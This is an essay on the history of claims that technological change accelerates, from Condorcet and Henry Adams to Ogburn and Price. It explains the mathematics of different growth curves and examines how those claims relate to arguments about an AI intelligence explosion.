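# Accelerating technological change: the history of the idea and its link to intelligence explosion arguments

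## What counts as acceleration

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological or social change rises over time. Writers have made this claim since the mid-nineteenth century, usually with a graph or a list of inventions, and several of them believed they had found a law. The American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure the acceleration. The sociologist William Ogburn looked for it in the stock of inventions, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price looked for it in counts of journals and papers. The journalist Alvin Toffler treated it as a force acting on people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation for world population that reached infinity in 2026. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later grouped dozens of trends under what he called the law of accelerating returns.

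A related idea came out of computing. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used much the same idea as the basis for his account of a technological singularity, a point past which people could no longer foresee events. Popular accounts often combine the intelligence explosion with the idea of accelerating technological change, treating centuries of acceleration as leading up to thinking machines. Whether the two ideas belong together depends on what "acceleration" means in each, and the word has several meanings.

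### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in the series 100, 110, 120, 130. The percentage growth rate therefore falls as the total grows, in this case from 10% in the first step to 8.3% in the third.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in 100, 200, 400, 800. Its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay constant. Exponential growth can be slow. A town that grows by 1% a year is growing exponentially, but its population takes about 70 years to double.

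In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in year 0 and takes 1,000 years to double, then 500 years to double again, then 250, then 125, and so on. It reaches 2 in year 1000, 4 in year 1500, 8 in year 1750 and 16 in year 1875. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before year 2000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Ten doublings leave just under two years, twenty leave about seventeen hours, and thirty leave about a minute, by which time the quantity has passed one billion. The curve's formula is y = 2,000/(2,000 − t), where t is the year. At t = 2,000, y has no finite value, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. The annual growth rate is y/2,000, which is 0.05% at the start, 0.1% after one doubling and 0.2% after two.

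A formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must stop describing anything real before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about AI. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and treats hyperbolic growth as a model that could fit well for a while before some limit takes over.

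Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Its equation is dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the term in parentheses is close to 1 and has little effect. As y nears K, the term shrinks toward zero and growth stops. With a ceiling of 1,000, one such curve runs 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564, 721, 838, 912. An observer who saw only the first four numbers would report steady doubling.

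How easily the curves pass for one another shows up when all four start at 100 and reach 200 in year 1000.

| Curve | Year 0 | 500 | 1000 | 1500 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 290 | 300 |
| Exponential | 100 | 141 | 200 | 283 | 373 | 400 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | no finite value |
| Logistic, ceiling 250 | 100 | 155 | 200 | 227 | 238 | 240 |

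In year 500 the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the four. Noise in real measurements makes it even harder to tell early on which curve growth is following. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth in AI software.

A single exponent distinguishes three of the curves. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fitted growth models to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote the growth equation as g = s × yᴮ, where g is the percentage growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, and s is a constant. Growth is linear if B is −1 and exponential if B is 0, since the growth rate then doesn't depend on size. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the 2,000-year example.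 Roodman thinks what matters is whether B exceeds 0, because any positive value makes growth faster than exponential. Any positive value also makes the equation reach infinity at a fixed date, which is later if B is small.

That last result depends on the form of the equation. If the doublings take 1,000 years, then 500, then 333, then 250, so that the *n*th takes 1,000/n years, the doubling times still shrink toward zero. But their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that a family of curves lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In his example, the monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, the quantity would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date. A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it looks.

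### Larger additions, rising rates and shrinking gaps

People who say that technology is accelerating may mean that each year adds more than the year before, which is true of all exponential growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) puts US economic growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, an income of $10,000 gains $200 in its first year. After 150 years it is about $195,000 and gains $3,900 a year, but the growth rate is still 2% and the doubling time is still 35 years. The additions can get larger even while the growth rate falls. In the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the additions are 3, 5, 7 and 9, while the percentage rate drops from 300% to 56%.

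A much stronger claim is that the percentage growth rate rises over time. World output seems to have grown this way over the very long run. Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, which is between fifteen and sixteen doublings. At a steady growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 780 years, but the latest took nineteen. The starting figure is a rough reconstruction (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year), but no plausible correction would turn the series into a steady exponential.

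Whether change appears to be accelerating often depends on the data series and period chosen. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of total world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. Recent decades alone give a third answer because, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the long acceleration slowed during the twentieth century and reversed over the last fifty years of the data.

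Whether invention has accelerated also depends on what is counted. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) plots the number of patents over time and finds a rapid early phase until about 1860, followed by exponential growth. It also counts distinct technological codes, the labels that classify what a patent is about, and finds that their number grew linearly until 1980, with no acceleration. It is not obvious which count better measures technological progress.

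Whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard ranking of players. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both are valid, and anyone who reports a percentage growth rate for "technology" or "intelligence" has already chosen a scale.

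Others mean that the gaps between great inventions seem to get shorter toward the present. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins wrote an equation for the dates of what he called mindsteps, basic changes in how people see the world. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reproduces the equation and notes that Hawkins had only five data points. It gives dates near 30,600 BCE, 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543 and 1926, with each gap a quarter of the one before, and all the remaining steps fall before 2053. The shrinking doublings follow the same arithmetic, with a factor of two instead of four.

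Shrinking gaps between milestones do not by themselves show that the growth rate is rising. A quantity that doubles every ten years takes 10 years to go from 100 to 200, then 5.8 years to reach 300, 4.2 to reach 400 and 3.2 to reach 500. These gaps shrink even though the growth is exponential, with a constant rate. They would all be ten years if the milestones were 100, 200, 400 and 800. We therefore can't infer the growth rate from a list of inventions without knowing how big a step each one was, and historians have no unit for that. They also know recent inventions in far more detail than ancient ones, which crowds the recent end of any list. Sandberg reports that the physicist Theodore Modis assembled a set of evolutionary turning points and saw a logistic curve in them, with the present about halfway up, while Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of change was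 doubling every decade.

### The intelligence explosion and its possible links to the older idea

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. In the current version of the idea, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, that workforce produces better AI systems, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months.

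An intelligence explosion is a claim about acceleration in the sense of a rising growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained proportional rise in the growth rate of AI technology, with computing hardware held fixed. Neither a temporary spurt nor a jump to a faster but constant rate would qualify. The paper mentions reaching infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition. Chan and colleagues require only a dramatic compression of progress, so a large enough jump to a constant rate would meet their definition. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has occurred.

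The older term "singularity" adds to the confusion because writers have used it for nearly all of these ideas. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature and treats accelerating change, self-improving technology and the intelligence explosion as distinct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already separated accelerating change from the intelligence explosion and from Vinge's unpredictable future. He argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends a smooth exponential in computing power to 2099 assumes that the arrival of smarter-than-human researchers would not change the curve, which believers in the intelligence explosion deny.

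The claim that older writers on acceleration anticipated the intelligence explosion could mean that they influenced later arguments for it. Historians test such claims with citations, letters and evidence of reading, since resemblance alone does not show influence. Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* presents late twentieth-century thinkers as following Henry Adams's analysis "often unknowingly", and people who do not know a text cannot have taken their ideas directly from it.

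Authors who never heard of each other may still describe the same research feedback loop, in which better technology increases the resources or minds that produce further technology. In the population version, better farming feeds more people, who have more ideas. In the AI version, better software supplies more artificial researchers. Ord traces several recent models of AI self-improvement to an equation that Jones published in 1995 to explain ordinary economic growth, with AI labour in place of human researchers. The loops have the same structure but may run at different speeds, since people take two decades to raise and software can be copied in minutes.

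The boldest link treats past acceleration as evidence for an intelligence explosion, on the reasoning that progress has sped up for ten thousand years, so machines will probably speed it up again. This works only if whatever drove the earlier acceleration also operates in the new case, and neither a chain of influence nor a similar equation guarantees that. Sandberg writes that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because using them presupposes that the cause is a large-scale process already under way. Good's argument depends on a machine that nobody had yet built, so past acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument to be sound.

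### The main texts, 1844 to 2005

- 1844: Friedrich Engels, *Outlines of a Critique of Political Economy*
- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines"
- 1907: Henry Adams, *The Education of Henry Adams*
- 1909: Henry Adams, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History"
- 1922: William Ogburn, *Social Change*
- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, "Tribute to John von Neumann"
- 1960: Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026"
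- 1961: Derek de Solla Price, *Science Since Babylon*
- 1963: Derek de Solla Price, *Little Science, Big Science*
- 1965: I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine"
- 1970: Alvin Toffler, *Future Shock*
- 1985: Ray Solomonoff, "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence"
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity"
- 1999: Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
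- 2001: Ray Kurzweil, "The Law of Accelerating Returns"
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*

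## Henry Adams and the first numerical laws of acceleration

### Condorcet and Engels on inherited knowledge

Henry Adams gave a doubling time for human progress in 1904. The idea that knowledge speeds its own growth was by then more than a century old, but its early proponents had not given a figure.

In the 1790s the French mathematician Condorcet, in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, described a loop between science and teaching. As a science advances, its proofs become shorter and more general, so students learn more of it in the same time. More people then know enough to contribute, and the science advances faster. He thought a young man leaving school in his day might know more mathematics than Newton had. Condorcet also argued that as facts multiply, people classify them and reduce them to general rules, so a mind of unchanged capacity can take in more. This was his answer to the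 fear that accumulating facts would eventually fill the mind and stop progress.

Condorcet called human improvement "indefinite", and used the length of life to distinguish two senses of the word. An indefinite quantity may rise forever toward a limit, or it may eventually exceed any given number. He thought nobody yet knew which sense applied to the human species. Neither sense requires acceleration, since a lifespan that gained one year per century would eventually exceed any number. In *Progress of the Human Mind*, a later translation of the same work, Condorcet wrote that progress would "doubtless vary in speed" but would never go backwards as long as the earth kept its place in the universe.

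Thomas Malthus wrote his essay on population (1798) partly to argue against Condorcet. He claimed that population tends to grow geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while the food supply grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4). Friedrich Engels attacked this in 1844 in the Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher, a journal that German radicals published in Paris. He asked where anyone had proved that the food supply grows only arithmetically, and he accused economists of ignoring science. Engels argued that science grows in proportion to the knowledge the last generation leaves behind, just as population grows in proportion to that generation's size, so science also grows geometrically.

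In modern notation, if K is the stock of knowledge and each generation adds c × K to it, a constant c gives exponential growth. Engels gave no value for c. His evidence was what chemistry had done for farming, thanks mostly to Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig. The argument also depends on c staying constant, and c will fall if the easy discoveries come first. Even with a constant c, refuting Malthus requires the harvest to keep up with the population, and doubling the knowledge of agricultural chemistry need not double the harvest.

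### Coal, steamships and the ten-year doubling

Adams was a historian looking for something to measure. According to Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor*, he first tried to plot history by the lives of great men, then by economics, and during the 1890s he turned to physical energy. In November 1900, after hours beside the dynamos at the Paris Exposition, he wrote to his friend John Hay, the US Secretary of State, that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up the speed.

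Adams had already tried a series of dates that year. *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis* (Burich, 1991) cites a letter in which he wrote that history changed course every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and gave the next term as "not 1920, but infinity". Burich notes that this would make the next term a singularity in the mathematical sense, and that Adams, who admitted he knew little mathematics, may not have understood what his equation implied. Adams chose infinity, which doesn't follow from equal thirty-year gaps, because he thought the energy of coal, iron and steam had changed the world so much since 1860 that the old sequence no longer held.

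Henry Adams wrote "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams*, in 1904. The private printing of 1907 and the later text differ on the dates and the formula. The ten-year doubling that other writers quote appears only in the later text, which Standard Ebooks' *A Law of Acceleration* reproduces.

Adams wrote that nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by its coal output, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. His figure measures the power people got from coal, so it combines a statistic for tonnage with his estimate that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power. Dividing out the gain in efficiency leaves a 16- to 21-fold rise in tonnage, which means tonnage doubled about every fourteen or fifteen years.

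Adams turned to ocean steamers to check his rule. In 1905 anyone who bought a passage could have the use of 30,000 horsepower. Seven halvings, one per decade, reduce that to 234 horsepower in 1835, which he considered accurate enough. But he named no actual engine of 1835 to compare with the 234, so he had checked his rule only against itself. Even a real engine would have been a weak test, because over seventy years a large error in the starting figure changes the doubling time only a little. If the true figure was 470 horsepower, the doubling time was 11.7 years, and if it was 117, the doubling time was 8.75. This also counts in Adams's favour, since a doubling time near ten years is right if early steamers had a few hundred horsepower.

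Adams knew of no data series for the temperatures that industry could reach or for the kinds of force discovered since 1800, so he applied the ten-year doubling time to them as well and called the estimate conservative. He regarded the number of people pursuing new forces as the truest measure, but his figures for it, a few scores or hundreds in 1838 and many thousands in 1905, were too imprecise to give a doubling time.

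A doubling every ten years is exponential growth, at a steady 7.2% a year. Adams's figures show acceleration in the stronger sense, a rising growth rate, only when he goes back before 1820. He suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and was willing to extend the same rate back to 1400. He had no statistics for this, and thought the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. Yet from 1400 to 1800, a quantity would grow by a factor of 256 if it doubled every fifty years, and by a factor of 65,536 if it doubled every twenty-five.

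His general point holds despite the missing data. If power had also doubled every ten years from 1400 to 1800, people in 1400 would have used about a trillionth of the power that people used in 1800, which we can reject without medieval statistics. Growth must have been much slower before the nineteenth century, so the rate rose at some point. Coal output from 1840 to 1900 cannot show how it rose or whether it would keep rising.

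Adams then proposed what he called a better rule, in which each century's attraction is the square of the previous century's. Starting from 2, the series runs 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Each step contains twice as many doublings as the last, so the doubling time halves every century. This is faster than exponential growth, but the quantity never becomes infinite at any date. Adams chose squares because they were simple and admitted that "any other formula would do as well."

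Adams took the word "attraction" from astronomy. A comet falling toward the sun speeds up because the pull grows stronger as the distance shrinks, and Adams pictured the human mind as such a comet, drawn on by the natural forces of coal, steam, electricity and radium. He treated these forces as sources of power and acceleration as their effect, whereas Alvin Toffler later described acceleration itself as a force acting on people.

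Adams projected the rate since 1800 forward to describe the Americans of 2000. Every one of them "would know how to control unlimited power", would think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine, and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. By his rule of doubling every ten years, an ocean liner in 2005 should have had about 31 million horsepower, and no shipyard has ever built anything close. The rule underestimated weapons. Adams wrote that bombs would double in force every ten years, which would make them sixteen times as powerful by 1945, but the atomic bombs of that year exceeded this forecast by a factor of thousands. He had taken the rate from coal, and there was little reason to expect it to fit ships or bombs.

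Adams insisted that a law of acceleration would not relax for human convenience, and he mocked the economists of John Stuart Mill's time, who had expected growth to settle into a stationary state and died still expecting it. But in the Standard Ebooks text he also lists ways the acceleration could end. The mind might swing round its sun like Newton's comet and pass into a new equilibrium, or it might break up like a meteor in the atmosphere. If it behaved like a plant, it would reach its limits of growth, a pattern now called logistic growth. He gave no method for telling in advance which would happen.

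### The square-root series of 1909

Five years later, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", Adams gave dates for future changes in human thought. He finished the essay on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams borrowed his framework from the American physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the conditions under which a substance exists as solid, liquid or vapour. He treated thought as such a substance, but replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume. In his account, when the three reach a critical point, thought passes abruptly into a new phase, as water turns to steam. He conceded at the outset that Gibbs had meant something different by "phase".

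Adams's sequence began with a very long phase of instinct, followed by a religious phase in which people explained events by unseen powers. The mechanical phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. Adams thought an electric phase had begun around 1900, because the physics of electromagnetism and radium was as foreign to an educated person of 1850 as Galileo's had been to the Church. He expected an ethereal phase next. Physicists then believed that an invisible medium called the ether carried light, and for Adams thinking in terms of ether meant pure mathematics and metaphysics, or thought concerned only with itself.

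Adams tried the comet again but this time rejected it because it did not fit his figures. By any physical standard, he wrote, the power of society was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. That is ten doublings, and no comet speeds up that fast. The comet's path would also have put humanity past its closest approach to the sun and already slowing down. So he replaced gravity with what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's. His illustrative values were 6, 36 and 1,296. The next value is about 1.7 million, which he described as a straight line to infinity.

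Adams dated the phases by supposing that, if motion squares from one phase to the next, each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The religious phase before it must then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The electric phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to 17.5, and end in 1917. The ethereal phase would last √17.5, or about four years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities ...".

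Adams left open what would happen at the limit. Thought might subside into an indefinitely long stationary period, the one Mill had foreseen. If people instead mastered the forces inside the atom, the result might be as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

Adams also considered readers who would not accept that the mechanical phase was over. If it lasted another hundred years, until 2000, it would have run for 400 years. The electric phase would then last √400, or 20 years, and the ethereal phase √20, or about four and a half. The ethereal phase would therefore end in mid-2024, which Adams gave as "about 2025". This is close to the 2026 date from Heinz von Foerster's population equation, but only by coincidence, because Adams's date depends on his adding a round hundred years.

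### How far the end date depends on Adams's choices

Adams called the effect of the extra century on the last term of his series negligible. He was right about the length of the last phase, which grows from 4.2 years to 4.5, but the end date moves by 103 years.

The following table repeats his calculation for other limits he mentioned. He thought a physicist might date the end of the mechanical phase to 1870, when the dynamo came into use, or might want another fifty years of experience after 1900. He also allowed that the phase could have begun at any time between about 1500 and 1700, depending on which discovery a historian thinks decisive.

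| Mechanical phase | Length in years | Electric phase ends | Ethereal phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 270 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1600–1950 | 350 | 1969 | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 | 2020 | 2024 |
| 1500–1900 | 400 | 1920 | 1924 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 | 1914 | 1918 |

Moving the start of the phase by two centuries shifts the final date by about six years, while moving its close shifts the final date by slightly more than the close itself moves. The final date of 1921 therefore depends mainly on Adams's choice of 1900 for the close, which was his judgement about physics. Had he chosen 1870, which he also found persuasive, thought would have reached its limit eighteen years before he finished the essay.

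The unit of time makes an even bigger difference. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years only when counted in years. If the same phase is counted as 3,600 months, its square root is 60 months, or five years, so the electric phase ends in 1905 and the ethereal phase later that year. In decades the two dates are 1955 and 1978, and in centuries they are 2073 and 2205. A law about history can't depend on whether the historian counts in months or decades. Squaring amounts of power has the same defect, but the ten-year doubling does not, because a doubling is the same in any unit.

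The terms of the series run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 years and never fall below one, so the total grows without limit and, unlike von Foerster's equation, gives no end date. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams had no phase to put after the ethereal one. His list of phases came from the physics of his time, and within a few decades most physicists had given up the ether.

Adams had measured only the growth of coal power over sixty years, and that growth rate was constant. But his dates for the phases require a rate that rises steeply from one phase to the next. He used "law of squares", "inverse squares" and "geometrical progression" as though they were the same rule, although only the last describes his coal figures.

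It is unclear how seriously Adams meant his scheme. He introduced it as a guess, made for the amusement of guessing, and left physicists to supply real values. In his introduction to the volume, Brooks Adams recalled that Henry loved to startle his guests with paradoxes but was intensely serious about his philosophy. Hatch judges the theory a failure as science and finds more value in it as metaphor. Burich thinks the point of the phases is discontinuity, meaning that events after a break no longer follow from what came before. That reading makes the dates harder to defend, because if the past stops being a guide after the next break, it cannot be used to date the one after that.

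### Stent's argument for an end of progress

Hatch compares Adams with the inventor Nikola Tesla, who in June 1900 also described humanity as a mass that forces accelerate, but who saw no practical limit to how far it could go. Adams saw a limit approaching. He believed that usable energy was running down and that human achievement must decline with it. The historian William Jordy, whom Hatch quotes, objected that oil from a failing well is no worse as fuel than the oil that came before it.

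Later writers used Adams's coal figures more than his phases. Allen (1952), in *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of a popular history of American life, began with the ten-year doubling and the godlike American of 2000. More recently, a Hudson Institute essay described society as climbing an "Adams curve" and compared periods of stagnation to stretches of a mountain trail where the hiker loses sight of the summit. If fast and slow periods both fit the curve, neither is evidence for it.

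The molecular biologist Gunther Stent accepted that progress was accelerating, but argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that if it keeps accelerating and there is a limit to it, it may soon be complete. Three decades later, at Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he again acknowledged his debt to Adams. People had come to believe in progress only with the Industrial Revolution, he said, because earlier change was too slow to notice within one lifetime. He credited Adams with recognizing that the rate of progress increases exponentially, and with explaining that the more people know, the easier the next step becomes. That explanation is closer to Engels's than to Adams's comet analogy, although Adams did write in 1909 that each force people master strengthens the attraction of the rest.

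Stent didn't need to know how many discoveries were possible, provided the number was finite and the total made so far kept doubling until the end. Suppose that total doubles every ten years. Once people have made 1% of all possible discoveries, the rest will take about 66 years. If the number of possible discoveries turns out to be a thousand times larger, that adds only about another century.

Both conditions are open to doubt. Condorcet had denied the first because he thought the facts of nature and their combinations were too many for the mind to exhaust. The second fails if discovery follows a logistic curve, because the last part then takes a very long time. Stent also had a psychological reason for expecting an end to progress. Kirkus Reviews summarized *The Coming of the Golden Age* as arguing that progress had depended on the work ethic and the satisfaction of conquering a hostile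 nature, and that its accelerating success was now undoing it. Prosperous people might stop seeking discoveries long before they ran out of things to find.

Stent's main example was his own field, molecular genetics. Dickerson's review of *The Coming of the Golden Age* described it as two independent books in one cover, the first a personal history of the field's "rise and fall". The example was unlucky, because within four years of the book's publication biologists were moving genes from one organism to another, and the field went on to sequence whole genomes.

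Stent never believed that acceleration would bring every goal within reach. In remarks at the 2000 symposium, published in Partisan Review, he doubted Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by the mid-twenty-first century scientists would understand the brain well enough to build a working artificial copy. He argued that the brain is so complex that nobody could be sure of having all the data needed to replicate it, however fast the data accumulated.

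## Why technology was said to feed on itself: Ogburn, Price and Toffler

Adams explained acceleration by natural forces that drew the mind on, as the sun draws a comet. William Ogburn looked for the cause in technology itself. He argued in *Social Change* (1922) that people make new inventions out of older ones, so a society with more inventions should produce new ones faster. Derek de Solla Price later found a similar pattern in scientific publishing, and Toffler's *Future Shock* described a cycle of innovation whose stages were all getting shorter.

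### Ogburn and the stock of inventions

Ogburn began with the fact that knowledge outlasts objects. An axe wears out, but the knowledge of how to make it passes to the next generation, which adds inventions of its own. Societies also lose techniques, and he mentioned a report that some Melanesian islanders had lost the art of making canoes. But societies had gained more techniques than they had lost, so the stock of knowledge had grown.

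The stock of existing culture limits what anyone can invent. Nobody could have built a streetcar during the last ice age, however clever they were. Need was not enough either. Earlier peoples wanted a reliable food supply and a way to keep babies alive more urgently than people did in 1922, but they lacked the means to invent them. Ogburn therefore amended the proverb about necessity and called existing culture the mother of invention. The new part of an invention is often small. Electricity, coils, batteries and circuits existed before the telegraph, and even its code had forerunners in the alphabet and signalling.

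Ogburn also had to consider whether people had become cleverer. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought that mental ability was nearly constant and that demand affected how people used inventions more than whether they made them.

Ogburn's main evidence was a list, collected by Dorothy Thomas, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn reasoned that if several people reach the same result at about the same time, the state of knowledge must have made it ready to find.

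Some of the entries fit this reasoning badly. The list credits one theorem about hexagons to Pascal in 1639, MacLaurin in 1719–20 and Bessel in 1820, and dates spread over 180 years are weak evidence that the discovery was due at a particular time. The laws of heredity appear under Mendel in 1865 and three other scientists in 1900. Three rediscoveries in one year support Ogburn, but Mendel had found the laws 35 years earlier with what was available then. Ogburn also argued that a list of inventions made only once would not count against him, because nobody needs to reinvent something that is already widely known. This is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to refute.

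The list is also evidence about what people invent, not how fast they invent it. Even if the knowledge of the 1870s made the telephone inevitable, twice as much knowledge might not have produced twice as many inventions. Testing this relationship requires counts of inventions over time, and Ogburn had few. He cited estimates that early toolmakers took about 25,000 years to move from one style of stonework to the next, whereas people of his own time could measure change in generations or decades. He also had US patent totals from 1840 onward, which he called valuable but fragmentary. He warned that any yearly list of inventions would exaggerate recent growth because recent records were fuller.

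If every invention led to the same number of new ones each year, the total would grow like money at compound interest. This is Engels's equation again, with inventions in place of knowledge. Ogburn used compound interest only as a comparison, because inventions are less alike than dollars. The steam engine, for example, made many more inventions possible than the turbine did. He expected growth to come in jumps, with a basic invention quickly leading to many others before the pace slowed, as happened when the Plains Indians adopted the horse. The rate would also depend on population, contact between peoples and hostility to new things. Ogburn thought a formula fitted to the past might fail for the future, though he still expected much faster change.

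### Price's fifteen-year doubling

Price had the counts that Ogburn lacked. In *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, he said the number of scientific journals had grown by about 5% a year since the seventeenth century. At that rate, the number doubles about every 15 years and grows roughly tenfold every 50. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for both papers and scientists, and a total increase of a little under a million-fold in nearly 300 years. That total is close to the 1,048,576-fold increase that 20 doublings of 15 years each would produce.

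He attributed this growth to "the ability of old science to breed new", and used citations to show how. The average paper received one citation a year, and a new paper cited about twelve earlier ones. A literature of 12,000 papers would therefore receive 12,000 citations a year, which is about as many as 1,000 new papers would make, so it would grow by about 8% a year.

The arithmetic doesn't show that old papers cause new ones. If governments had simply hired 8% more scientists every year, and each new paper still cited a dozen others, the average paper would again receive one citation a year, because each citation in one paper is a citation to another. The 8% figure is also a little high, since it implies a doubling every nine years.

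Price also suggested a way of measuring science by which it may not have been accelerating at all. He thought it was about as hard for an author to go from 100 papers to 200 as from one to two. If so, the natural measure of scientific achievement is the logarithm of the number of papers, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. On that scale, three centuries of exponential growth become a straight line, which means science advanced at a constant speed.

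Price did not expect the doublings to continue. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that science had grown by five orders of magnitude and that another two would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). Growing by two orders of magnitude takes fewer than seven doublings, so he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. In their foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield note that he emphasized the logistic shape of the curve more than its exponential part.

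On Price's account, science would run out of money before it ran out of people. According to a June 1963 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, he expected the number of good scientists to grow only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while costs grew as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money, more than twice the gross national product of the United States. Platt (1965) likewise compared big research to a colony of bacteria beginning to exhaust its food.

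By 1965 Price thought the slowdown had begun around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He calculated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, or 30 to 45 years, however high the ceiling is. This follows from the logistic equation, in which the ratio of the amount reached to the amount remaining doubles in each period. The ratio is 1 to 1 halfway to the ceiling and 8 to 1 three periods later, when the quantity has reached 89% of the ceiling.

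World science kept growing well past those dates. In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend collected figures for new PhDs in five countries and found that the total had doubled roughly every 18 years since 1961. US numbers began to level off in 1971, but China's growth from the 1980s made up for it. Price had thought developing countries might keep the world total doubling while the leading countries slowed. Gastfriend's estimate is rough because most of his figures for countries other than the United States began in 1999, and he extended them backward in a straight line.

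Publication counts give a similar doubling time. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found average growth of 4.10% a year since the beginnings of modern science, or a doubling every 17.3 years. But a model with separate growth rates for five periods fitted the counts better than a single steady rate. The boundaries between the periods matched events such as industrialization and the Second World War. Price's constant growth rate was therefore an average over faster and slower periods.

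An earlier paper by Bornmann and Mutz with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), suggests that the growth rate itself rose. In one analysis, the rate was 0.28% a year until about 1750, then 3.10% until the late 1920s, then 9.35% until about 2002. The doubling time fell from 250 years to 22 and then to 8. But Bornmann and Mutz estimated past output from the works that recent papers cite. Scientists stop citing most old papers, so this method undercounts early science and makes growth look steeper than it was.

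### Why most scientists are always alive

Price opened *Little Science, Big Science* by stating that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. Toffler repeated the figure as 90% and took it as one sign of how much faster new ideas were arriving. Any steady exponential growth in the number of scientists produces a figure of this kind, so it isn't specific to the 1960s.

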